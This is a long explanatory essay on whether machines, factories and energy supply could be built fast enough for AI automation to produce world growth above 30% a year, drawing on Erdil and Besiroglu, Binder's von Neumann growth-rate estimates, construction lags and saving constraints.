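# Whether capital can be built fast enough for explosive economic growth from AI

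## The objection and the growth argument it challenges

Some economists and AI forecasters think that once AI can do the work people do now, world output could grow by 30% or more a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. They call this explosive growth. One doubt is whether capital could grow fast enough. Capital means the produced things used to make other things, such as machines, buildings, power plants, computers and robots. An economy that doubles in under three years has to roughly double its capital in the same time, and it is far from clear that anyone can build that fast.

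Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, took up this doubt in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against explosive growth. They define such growth as a year in which world output, after inflation, is more than 30% above its highest value in any earlier year, so merely recovering from a crash does not count. A bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, set out in *Explosive Growth Bet*, uses the same test with a deadline of January 2043, but also counts a 30% jump in world energy use.

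At 30% growth a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3), compared with 23 years at 3%. This threshold is high even compared with recent forecasts. In the "extreme" scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15%.

### Why workers limit growth today

Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that if a country keeps adding machines while its workforce and technology stay the same, every worker eventually has as many as they can use, and another machine adds very little to output. With the values that Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 23%, whereas doubling both machines and workers doubles it.

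Economists call an input accumulable if people can get more of it by reinvesting output. Machines are accumulable, but workers no longer are. Until the late 19th century, richer societies had more children, but then birth rates fell as incomes rose, so higher output stopped leading to more workers. Better technology partly makes up for the shortage of workers, though people have to do the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that capital has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, and that capital accumulation alone does not explain most of the rise in incomes.

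AI that could replace a worker would change this, because a firm could add workers by spending its profits on more chips. The added machines and AI labour would produce more output to reinvest, and a fixed workforce would no longer slow growth. Economists who doubt the forecast accept this part of it. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that growth explodes in an undergraduate growth model if capital can replace labour. They dispute the assumptions this would require in practice, including fast automation across the whole economy and no scarce physical inputs. They consider growth of 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

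### The digital-worker model

Erdil and Besiroglu have an argument that AI research would speed up technology, and a simpler one that needs no new technology at all. In the simpler one, output Y depends on the number of workers L and the value of other capital K:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L counts people and also AI systems that each do one person's work. A stands for the level of technology. They set it so that the formula reproduces the US economy of 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. The economy saves a share s of its output and invests it, partly in AI workers at c dollars each and partly in ordinary capital. Growth is fastest when 70% of the investment goes to AI workers, and it then settles at a steady rate of

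g ≈ 1262 × s × c^(−0.7)

less an allowance for wear. The constant 1262 is A, about 2,337, multiplied by 0.54, a factor that comes from the 70/30 split. Doubling the saving rate doubles growth. Doubling the price of an AI worker cuts growth by about 38%, since the price of ordinary capital stays the same.

For c, they start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar spent on hardware in 2023 bought about 2 × 10^18 operations a year. Dividing the first yearly figure by the second gives $15,000 per worker, and 15,000^(−0.7) is about 0.0012, so growth comes to 1.5 × s per year. A saving rate of 0.2, in line with past rates in Western countries, then gives growth of 0.30. This rate is continuously compounded and amounts to 35% over a year. The 30% threshold corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.26, which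 requires a saving rate of about 0.17.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, towards the high end of estimates, c rises to $150,000 and an economy would have to save everything it produced to reach 0.30. Falling chip prices lower c, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about two and a half years for those prices.

The worked case treats depreciation as negligible, but its hardware cost estimate is based on a chip that runs for three years. If a third of the AI workforce wears out each year, the saving rate needed for a growth rate of 0.30 rises from 0.2 to about 0.36, not counting depreciation of other capital. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that heavy depreciation would double the required saving rate to 0.4, and reply that East Asian countries have saved that much.

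The $15,000 price of an AI worker covers only computing and electricity, not a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at around $100,000 each. Adding one to every AI worker would raise c to $115,000 and cut growth at a saving rate of 0.2 to about 7% a year. That figure is too low as a forecast, because many jobs need no robot and mass production would make robots cheaper, but it shows how much the result depends on leaving robots out.

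The model also holds the price of chips fixed no matter how many the economy buys. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. A digital workforce in the billions would need far more chip factories, and buyers would bid up the price of chips while those factories were being built. Erdil and Besiroglu list both omissions and say they do not strongly endorse the calculation.

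### Where the objection comes in

In the model, savings become working machinery immediately. The objection, as Erdil and Besiroglu put it, is that physical capital may have "intrinsic timescales", as population does, that stop anyone from accumulating it arbitrarily quickly. More money can pay for more factories, but past some point it may not get them built any sooner. Some who expect rapid industrial growth concede a version of this. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* accepts that millions of copies of an AI system could run almost immediately, while millions of humanoid robots would take years to make.

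Limits on land and energy restrict how large the economy can become, which is a separate question from how fast capital can be built. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up land could grow nearly a hundredfold. At 30% a year, an economy takes almost 18 years to grow a hundredfold, so neither limit rules out a long burst of explosive growth.

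Slow automation is another, separate worry. AI might master office work decades before it masters plumbing, and the gains would then arrive too gradually for growth to reach 30% in any single year. The capital objection applies even if the AI for every job were ready tomorrow, because somebody would still have to build the machines for it to run.

### What the critics claim

The economist Benjamin Jones comes closest to this objection in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report. He argues that doubling productivity every 2.5 years would almost certainly mean installing new capital equipment each time, with high adjustment costs. Going from horses to aircraft required airports, supply chains and new skills, and made the stables worthless. Repeating a change of that size every few years would be very hard, and the owners of the old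 equipment would resist it. He adds that more machines often don't produce more of what people want. For example, a larger fleet of self-driving cars doesn't get people across town faster, and may make traffic worse.

The point about new equipment holds even without new technology. If capital doubles every 2.6 years, half of it is always less than 2.6 years old, even if nobody scraps anything.

Davidson replied that average income could rise a hundredfold if everyone consumed what people spending $1 million a year consume now, and that this would not take much new infrastructure. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that such growth needs unimagined inventions, but it does little to show that the growth could happen quickly, because billions of people living like millionaires would need the houses, vehicles and clinics that millionaires use. Jones objected instead that catching up with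 existing living standards is a different problem from advancing the frontier, though he allowed that a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a sustained run.

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, bases his objection on the number of obstacles more than on the size of any one. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, he gave a 10–20% chance that advanced AI would bring a decade of growth at ten times the past century's rate, while Besiroglu gave 65%. Clancy's obstacles include the need for robots that engineers have yet to develop, scarce raw materials, and the time it takes to build rockets or wait a season for crops to grow. He doubts that any of these would stop explosive growth alone. But each slows some sectors, and as the products of the other sectors become cheap, those sectors shrink as a share of output.

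Besiroglu answered that people can do much slow work in parallel, for example by launching dozens of test rockets at once instead of one a year. This works well for experiments but helps less with capital, because capital compounds in rounds, and each round of factories needs the steel and machinery that the previous round makes. Starting many factories together does not shorten the wait between rounds. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu named delays in investment as a consideration the two had not discussed.

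In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond challenges the assumed returns to capital rather than the speed of building it. In these models, output rises in proportion to capital once AI replaces labour, an assumption Hammond calls a knife edge. If returns are slightly less than proportional, growth eventually fades, and if they are slightly more, output accelerates towards infinity.

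This is correct about the very long run, but it matters much less for the first few doublings. If output rose with capital to the power 0.9, growth would slow by only about a fifth after capital had increased tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that better technology from AI research could make up for returns as low as 0.68. Hammond doubts this, expecting extra research to yield less and less without a major breakthrough.

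Hammond's second argument is that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, raises a related concern that large-scale automation would push up investment's share of output and shrink the consumer market that rewards AI innovation. At a saving rate of 0.2, people still consume four-fifths of output, so the worry is weak in Erdil and Besiroglu's main case. It is considerably stronger if robots and wear push the required saving rate towards 0.4 or beyond.

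### The Chinese precedent and the verdict

Erdil and Besiroglu answer the capital objection with a historical example, China, which grew by about 10% a year for a sustained period and by about 15% at its peak. They argue that explosive growth needs only double that peak rate, and that AI could help build the capital.

The comparison makes their case look somewhat stronger than it is. Using a peak year is legitimate because their definition requires only one year of 30% growth. But for sustained growth the relevant figure is 10%, which would have to triple to reach 30%. Output doubles in about seven years at 10% and in five at 15%.

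China was also catching up, so it could adopt methods that richer countries had already worked out and import machines it did not yet know how to make. The world as a whole has no one to import from, so every machine for a worldwide expansion has to come from factories that already exist. Hammond similarly objects that this was "growth from a much lower base", and compares it to a car, where going from 0 to 60 mph in four seconds is survivable but going from 60 to 600 in the same time may not be. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), uses China to convey how extreme even the 15% scenario is.

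Still, China's record doesn't set an upper limit on growth. China relied on human workers to do the building, and their limited supply held down the return on each new machine. Full automation would remove that constraint. China's record supports the claim that a very large economy can double in about seven years, but it doesn't explain how one could double in 2.6.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the objection is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10% to 33%. They start from a rough historical base rate of 40% for some new bottleneck appearing before growth speeds up tenfold, and lower it. They assess land, energy and capital together and give no separate probability for capital.

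Apart from China, their case on capital rests on a calculation in which investment delays of a few years slow growth but don't stop it. They also write that delays give no reason to expect explosive growth to fail if the world can expand its capital stock by 30% a year. That is true, but whether the world can expand it that fast is disputed.

Later modelling at Epoch AI has not settled the question. *GATE* (2025), a model of the transition to an automated economy, includes adjustment costs for building up capital and computing power. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE still produces explosive growth around the point of full automation, even with several extra frictions. They acknowledge that GATE does not explicitly model robotics, which would make up much of the capital needed for physical work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) addresses the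 question more directly by assuming that labour is free and examining how fast existing factories, machines and infrastructure could produce more of themselves.

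## How fast fully automated industry could reproduce itself

If machines did all the work, including making more machines, growth would depend on how long industry took to build a complete copy of itself. If the world's steelworks, machine shops, power plants and robot factories could together build another full set in a year, output could double every year. This is the main reply to the objection that capital can't be built fast enough for explosive growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out capital, because there are too few workers to staff extra factories.

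Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also wrote *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that estimates the copying time from official US statistics.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The estimate relies on a model that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1937. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

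An imaginary economy has 100 identical machines and two industries. Each machine in the metalworks produces 12 tonnes of metal a year. Each machine in the workshop uses 4 tonnes of metal a year to build one new machine. The economy grows fastest with 25 machines in the metalworks and 75 in the workshop, because the metalworks then produces 25 × 12 = 300 tonnes a year, exactly what the workshop needs to build 75 machines. If 10 of the 100 machines wear out each year, the economy gains 65 machines overall. At that growth rate of 0.65 a year, it doubles in about 13 months.

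The growth rate depends heavily on the mix of industries and less on productivity in any one of them. With 60 machines in the metalworks and 40 in the workshop, the economy would have 560 tonnes of metal left over for saucepans, but it would grow at 0.30 a year instead of the maximum 0.65. If the ore got worse and each machine in the metalworks yielded only 6 tonnes, 40 machines would have to work there, and the maximum rate would fall to 0.50.

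QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* covers economies with any number of goods. Such an economy has a maximum growth rate as long as it produces every good it uses and no industry makes something from nothing. In von Neumann's solution the growth rate equals the interest rate, so an economy growing this fast would face high interest costs for every month that money was tied up in a half-built factory.

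For a real economy, the calculation starts from input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. These give the materials and services that an industry uses up per dollar of output (A). Other statistics give the buildings and equipment it holds per dollar of yearly output (B) and the part of them it has to replace each year (D). If x is the list of every industry's output and g is the growth rate, then

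x = A x + D x + g B x

Output has to replace the inputs that industry uses up and the capital that wears out, and supply the new capital industry needs to grow at rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the g at which some mix of industries, all with positive output, produces exactly enough to do this.

### Binder's estimates with today's methods

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this to 398 US industries, using tables for 2017. Binder starts with about $27 trillion of private buildings and equipment and adds $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities. Binder then adds two new industries that replace the workers. One makes robot bodies at $30,000 each, and each robot works nearly around the clock, doing the work of about four people. The other runs data centres, where $425,000 of capital replaces about 130 people. Together, the robot body and the computing cost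 roughly $11,000 for each manual worker replaced. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure, based on the same estimate of how much the brain computes, was $15,000 without a robot body.

If plants keep their current hours, the rate is 0.56 a year, so industry doubles in about 15 months. If they run day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance, the rate is 0.79 and industry doubles in under 11 months. Free labour would raise these rates only to 0.61 and 0.85. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rates fall to 0.33 and 0.46.

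Robots and data centres matter so little because they make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Machinery makes up 17%, compared with 1% of the US economy today, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with 5%. An economy has to shift towards this mix before it can grow at the von Neumann rate, and that shift takes several years in a separate model by Binder.

Binder then allows for more expensive mining and energy, construction lags (the time from committing resources to new capital until it starts producing), and consumption. All rates below are continuous annual rates.

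| | Current hours | Day and night, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| After consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At current hours, the final rate of 0.23 falls short of the 0.26 threshold for explosive growth. It amounts to about 26% a year, a doubling time of three years. Running plants day and night raises the rate to 0.32, or about 38% a year, so on these numbers, whether full automation brings explosive growth depends on how many hours the factories run. Binder expects an automated economy to land somewhere between the last two columns because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, which seems reasonable. The model assumes that a machine lasts the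 same number of years however hard it runs, but if wear rose with use, the day-and-night rate before consumption would drop by only about 0.025.

Allowing for consumption roughly halves growth, as it would if people reinvested half of what remained after replacing worn-out capital. They reinvest far less today. Binder gives a faster figure, a doubling every 20 months, for an economy that reinvests half its output. That is a growth rate of 0.42 a year, close to half of the 0.79 that applies before any allowance for mining or construction lags.

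The United States does not seem unusually favourable. In coarser data for 15 other rich countries, the rate with free labour runs from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, and the US figure on the same basis is 0.54. Binder leaves out Britain, because its capital figures are unreliable, and Ireland, because multinationals shift profits there, which inflates its measured output. Binder could not find good data for China.

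A bigger weakness is that the US capital statistics cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, so the model gives each of the 398 industries the average capital requirement of its group. It therefore understates the capital needed for any essential product that requires far more than its group's average. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested advanced chips as an example, and Binder, though sceptical, acknowledged that the model might be missing such a bottleneck.

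### Oil and the switch to electricity

Binder doubles the capital that mines and oil and gas fields need per unit of output. This allowance is probably too small for mining and energy as a whole, but it is about right for metals. Copper is the bulk metal most at risk from declining ore grades. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% now, and an economy ten times today's size would need 3.3 times as much mining capital per tonne of copper. But a fast-growing economy uses far more iron than copper, and iron ore is plentiful. Worse ores of all kinds reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02.

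Oil would limit growth sooner than natural gas or coal. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that an economy five times today's size would need more oil than is left. Natural gas would last for several doublings and coal for many more, with severe harm to the climate.

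An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would grow more slowly. If the whole grid ran on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, the day-and-night rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45. With nuclear power, it would fall to 0.50. Neither figure includes the effects of construction lags or consumption. If those cut growth in the same proportion as in the table, the rate would be about 0.21 with solar and 0.23 with nuclear, both below the threshold.

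One reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable solar grid, and Binder agreed in a reply included in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. More storage would lower the solar figure further. But a real grid would mix sources, wind alone gives 0.65 before storage, and batteries are getting cheaper. With today's production methods, a fully electric economy is still close to the 30% line and could easily fall below it.

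### Letting the methods change

These figures all assume the production methods of 2017. Binder considers this conservative, because firms chose those methods to suit human workers and their wages. The third part of the series estimates how much faster an economy could grow if AI chose the methods, without any new technology. It starts from a rate of 0.68 a year, which assumes that plants run day and night and that builders match the fastest construction times on record, with no regulatory delay.

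The simplest change is to remove everything that exists only for workers, such as offices, payroll departments, lunch contracts and drivers' cabs. This raises the rate to 0.88.

Better management would also raise output somewhat. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the full gap between good and bad plants.

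Firms would also want cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a sensible purchase when interest rates are 5%, but in an economy that doubles every year, it would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life, so paying extra for durability would waste money.

The last change is to use more labour and less machinery, since robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage. Together, the four changes give a rate of 1.28, or 1.41 under more optimistic assumptions about equipment.

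Historical data provide another way to estimate the effect of cheap labour. US firms have spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. As a result, the von Neumann rate for the US economy has more than halved since 1947. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this as a sign that older, labour-intensive methods would suit an economy with cheap robots. Binder found 97 products similar enough across the decades to compare, and had a computer choose the cheapest method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Using only the products that can be compared in units such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and excluding offices and the like, the rate is 1.12. With all 97 products, and assuming better management and cheaper equipment, it is between 1.69 and 1.84.

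Binder's central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Consumption would still roughly halve that rate. Binder is most confident about removing offices and other human overheads, which is also the easiest step to believe. The limits on how cheap and short-lived equipment could become are much less certain, because the AI model Claude supplied them as engineering judgements without measurements. The estimate for switching to labour is also weak, because it extrapolates to a wage fall of more than 90% from studies of how firms respond to small wage differences.

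Binder did not recalculate how much running out of oil would slow growth under these new methods, and limits on energy could undo much of the gain. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with an economy without human overheads that grows at 1.15 a year before lags, then considers replacing its fossil fuels with electricity from current solar panels. The rate drops to 0.48 because the solar power industry needs about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. Halving that for consumption gives 0.24, just under the threshold. Binder thinks much lighter panels could produce enough to replace themselves within weeks, but they would need technology that nobody yet makes at scale.

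### Other estimates of the copying time

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, writing for Forethought in 2025, got a doubling time of about a year from two rougher calculations. One divides the physical capital in US manufacturing by the value that manufacturing adds in a year. They print these as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion for 2022, which must be meant as trillions, but the ratio is the same either way and gives a doubling time of about two years. They cut this to a year or less by guessing that AI management might make factories two to four times as productive. The ratio also leaves out the mines, power plants and roads that factories depend on, which input-output tables include.

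Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would earn back its cost in five months. But new robot factories would also be needed, and building them within months would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about one year because AI would take over the engineering and management that make up part of a robot's cost today.

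The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates are not independent, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the capital ratio. Davidson and Hadshar also end their appendix with an estimate of "on the order of a few years", which is longer than the one in their main text.

Older work on self-replicating machines suggests longer replication times for large systems. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some of them only proposals. Time rises with the fourth root of mass, so a replicator 10,000 times heavier takes ten times as long. They expect self-contained machines at least a metre across to need months or years. A 100-tonne lunar factory that NASA proposed in the early 1980s would have taken a year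 to copy itself, and Freitas's design for a 443-tonne space probe would have taken 53.7 years.

Taken literally, their formula gives a million-tonne industrial complex a replication time of about 100 years. But the formula mostly describes living things, which grow as single bodies, whereas builders can work on thousands of parts of an industrial region at once. Mass predicts replication time poorly even among the machines, since the probe is about four times as heavy as the lunar factory but takes over fifty times as long to replicate. Freitas and Merkle leave open whether the biological pattern applies to machines. They estimate that copying a modern industrial park or machine shop would take months to a year, which is consistent with Binder's figures.

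Their doubts about large replicators were mainly commercial. A millionfold expansion takes about 20 doublings, or 2 to 20 years. Investors would have to pay skilled people to operate the machines remotely all that time, and the finished factory might be obsolete. Full automation would eliminate the operators' wages but not the risk of obsolescence.

### Full automation, constant returns and GDP

Binder's rates apply only if machines can do every task that production needs. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti doubt that this will happen quickly. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the tasks that still need people as weak links, which hold back output however productive everything else becomes. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that firms have historically automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At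 that pace, automating half of them would take about 35 years, though AI may well speed this up. They call the measurement "heroic" because it relies on an AI research tool.

Binder answers that a few tasks that still needed people would do little to limit growth at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of people. The argument works well for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but less well for tasks that take years of training. It also weakens fast as the share of tasks that need people grows. If a third of tasks still needed people, production could only triple.

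The model also assumes constant returns, meaning that twice as many mines, factories and power plants produce twice as much. This assumption already fails as ores get worse and oil gets scarcer, so without new technology growth would slow as the economy expanded. But production also gets cheaper with experience, which would speed growth up. Forethought estimates from the records of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. A steady von Neumann rate is therefore a reasonable guide only to the first few doublings.

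Binder's estimates also can't be compared directly with Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% threshold for explosive growth, because they measure physical output and the threshold refers to GDP. Binder does not convert output into GDP because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

Factory output can grow much faster than GDP because GDP growth is an average across everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on each thing. Suppose factory output doubles in a year while services that people still want from other people, such as childcare and live music, grow by 2%. If each accounts for half of spending, GDP grows by 51%. If factory goods become so cheap that they make up only a tenth of spending, GDP grows by about 12%, even though factory output still doubles.

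Heavy investment limits this effect, because GDP includes new machines and buildings as well as consumer goods. If half of spending went to capital goods, growing at 38% a year, and half to consumption, growing at 5%, GDP would grow by about 21%. That is faster than China has grown in any year on record, but still below 30%. The energy-use test in Barnett and Sanders's bet partly avoids this problem.

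## How construction time, saving and today's industrial mix slow the first doubling

Binder's estimate that automated industry could double roughly every year applies to an economy that already has the right mix of factories. Today's economy makes many restaurant meals and few machine tools, consumes most of its output, and often takes years to build a new power plant. This would slow growth, especially in the first few years after full automation.

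### What a delay does to growth

Erdil and Besiroglu examine investment delays in an appendix. They use a single kind of capital, K, and let output be Y = A × K, where A is yearly output per dollar of capital. People save a share s of output and intend to invest all of it. Actual investment, I, trails behind and closes the gap at a rate η:

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η × (sY − I)

The average delay is 1/η years. If η is 0.5, a dollar of investment takes two years on average to become productive capital, though some dollars take weeks and others take many years.

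When everything grows at a steady rate g, investment equals g × K and itself grows at rate g. Substituting this into the second equation gives

g² + ηg = Asη

Without any delay, the growth rate is A × s, which is 0.30 in Erdil and Besiroglu's main case. A two-year delay lowers the rate to 0.21, which cuts growth over a year from 35% to 23%. Returning to 0.30 would require an A × s of 0.48, so the economy would have to save 32% of its output instead of 20%.

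Erdil and Besiroglu think the likely delay is a few years. They calculate that growth falls to 62% of its undelayed rate when η equals A × s, but say this effect can be "safely ignored" because A and s are so uncertain. In their main case, though, the delay would be 3.3 years and growth would be about 20% a year, well below their 30% threshold.

They also say that delays have little effect unless much longer than 18 months. That figure relies on an A of 2/3 per year, but their digital-worker model implies an A of about 1.5. Since 2/3 is 1 divided by 1.5, they probably inverted the fraction. Using 1.5 reduces the figure from 18 months to eight. Because their main case is only slightly above the threshold, an average delay of six and a half months would bring growth below 30% a year.

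Their point about uncertainty is still fair. If chip prices halved once, A × s would rise from 0.30 to 0.49, enough to make up for a two-year delay.

The equations are also a little generous to construction, because some of every investment starts producing almost immediately, whereas a half-built power plant produces nothing. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a fixed lag of τ years:

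g = a × e^(−gτ)

Here a is the growth rate without a lag. Investors paid for today's new capital τ years ago, from the output of an economy e^(−gτ) times the size of today's. The faster an economy grows, the smaller it was τ years ago relative to today, so a given lag reduces growth more when growth is faster.

| Growth without a lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag | Longest lag that allows 30% a year |
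|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 6 months |
| 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 4.2 years |
| 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 6.6 years |

A two-year lag cuts growth by a third in the top row and by almost two-thirds in the bottom row. But growth in the bottom row starts much higher. An economy that could grow at 1.50 without lags would still pass the 30% threshold if everything took six years to build, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's main case would miss it if the lag were much longer than six months. Consumption reduces this margin. If it halved the undelayed rate of 1.50, the longest lag that still allowed 30% growth would fall to four years.

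When construction lags are long, better machines raise growth surprisingly little. With a two-year lag, doubling a from 1.50 to 3.00 raises growth only from 0.52 to 0.72, and cutting the lag to one year would raise it as much. Binder's fastest rates therefore depend heavily on quick construction. They also leave out order backlogs, such as the multi-year waits for turbines and transformers, because waiting for an order to be started isn't part of construction time. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy in steady growth, but backlogs seem likely in the early years, when everyone would be ordering the same equipment at once.

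### Paying more to build faster

*GATE*, Epoch AI's transition model, has no construction lag. Under its adjustment costs, investors can add capital as fast as they like but pay more per unit when they hurry. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI gives the cost of adding an amount i of ordinary capital in a year as

i + a × i² / (2K)

where K is the existing stock and a is set to one year. This is a mild penalty. Expanding the capital stock by 30% a year while replacing what wears out would make new capital about 16% more expensive.

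Epoch AI describes a much harsher penalty than this, saying that investors who spent an amount equal to the whole capital stock in one year would lose around 70% of the money to adjustment costs. By its own formula, they would lose about 27% and the other 73% would become capital, so the documentation seems to have swapped the two shares.

The penalty is much steeper for chips. Adding as much computing hardware in a year as already exists costs ten times the normal price. Epoch AI chose this multiple because chip factories are slow to build and their supply chains are hard to expand.

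Even so, a planner in GATE who pays enough gets the capital immediately. The capital objection is that this can't happen, so GATE's prediction of explosive growth is weak evidence against it. Potlogea and Ho tested three extra frictions: developers underinvest in research because others share the benefits, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers can't change jobs. They didn't test construction time.

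GATE's frictions are so weak that the best plan found with it would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho say they can't fully explain the gap between this and actual investment. Epoch AI also warns that the model is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation, the period that matters most here.

### Changing what industry makes

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long today's economy would take to start growing at full speed. Binder begins with a simple case in which investors build a fully automated set of industries alongside the existing economy. The new industries reinvest everything they make and grow at a rate g, and the old economy keeps adding a share f of its own output. After T years, the new industries' capital equals (f/g) × (e^(gT) − 1) times the old economy's yearly output. Total output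 has doubled when this reaches k, the capital-output ratio (the capital needed per unit of yearly output). That happens after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

With a growth rate of 0.6 and a capital-output ratio of 3, diverting 13% of output gives a doubling in 4.5 years. The United States already spends about that share on buildings, equipment and housing. Diverting only 0.1% still gives a doubling in 12.5 years. Binder's own results are similar, at about five and twelve years.

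The growth rate matters more than the size of the initial investment. If g were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the first doubling would take almost seven years with 13% diverted. Growth also starts slowly. In the 4.5-year case, total output grows by 6% in the first year and 26% in the fourth, and annual growth doesn't pass 30% until the fifth.

This formula assumes that money turns straight into whatever machines the new industries need, but few factories make those machines. Binder therefore built a more detailed model of 71 US industries, in which a computer searches for the fastest route from today's mix of industries to the one that grows fastest. In the model, no industry can produce more than its plants allow, and new capital has to come from the output left after replacing used inputs and worn-out equipment and maintaining today's consumption.

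Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer, and electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, because all production needs energy.

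If plants keep their current hours, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 to double again. If plants run day and night, the first doubling takes 2.4 years and the second takes 1.4. Some of the speedup in the first doubling is a one-off gain from running existing plants for more hours.

Scrapping or converting old buildings hardly helps. The model starts with about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people are still using most of it, and housing is poorly suited to industrial uses such as steelmaking. Even if builders could recover nearly all the value of what they took apart, they would save a few months at most.

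### Saving through the first years

Those times depend on people accepting no increase in consumption while output multiplies. With plants running day and night, investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder says no real economy would hold consumption down for that long.

Binder also ran the model with a cap on saving and with construction lags. Saving here includes money spent replacing worn-out capital. The table shows the results for utilities when plants run day and night, with average yearly growth in brackets.

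| Saving rate | Construction lag | First doubling | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years (31%) | 1.9 years (44%) |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years (17%) | 2.3 years (35%) |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years (14%) | 3.2 years (24%) |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years (11%) | Over 3.3 years (under 24%) |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years, which concedes a good deal to the capital objection. Even if half of output were saved, plants ran day and night and the lag were only six months, energy supply would grow by an average of 17% a year during the first doubling, close to China's best year of economic growth. The average would reach 35% only in the second doubling.

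At a saving rate of 30%, growth averages less than 30% a year in both doublings. This is the more worrying result, because Epoch AI puts the world's current saving rate at about 27%. At today's saving rate, an economy would take more than eight years to quadruple its energy supply, even after machines had taken over all the work.

However, GDP also includes new machines, and machinery output would rise much faster than energy supply. Growth also speeds up during each doubling, so it could exceed 30% in a single year while the average for the doubling was still well below that, and Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires only one such year. With 50% saving, the model suggests a delay of about four years before explosive growth, which is far from ruling it out.

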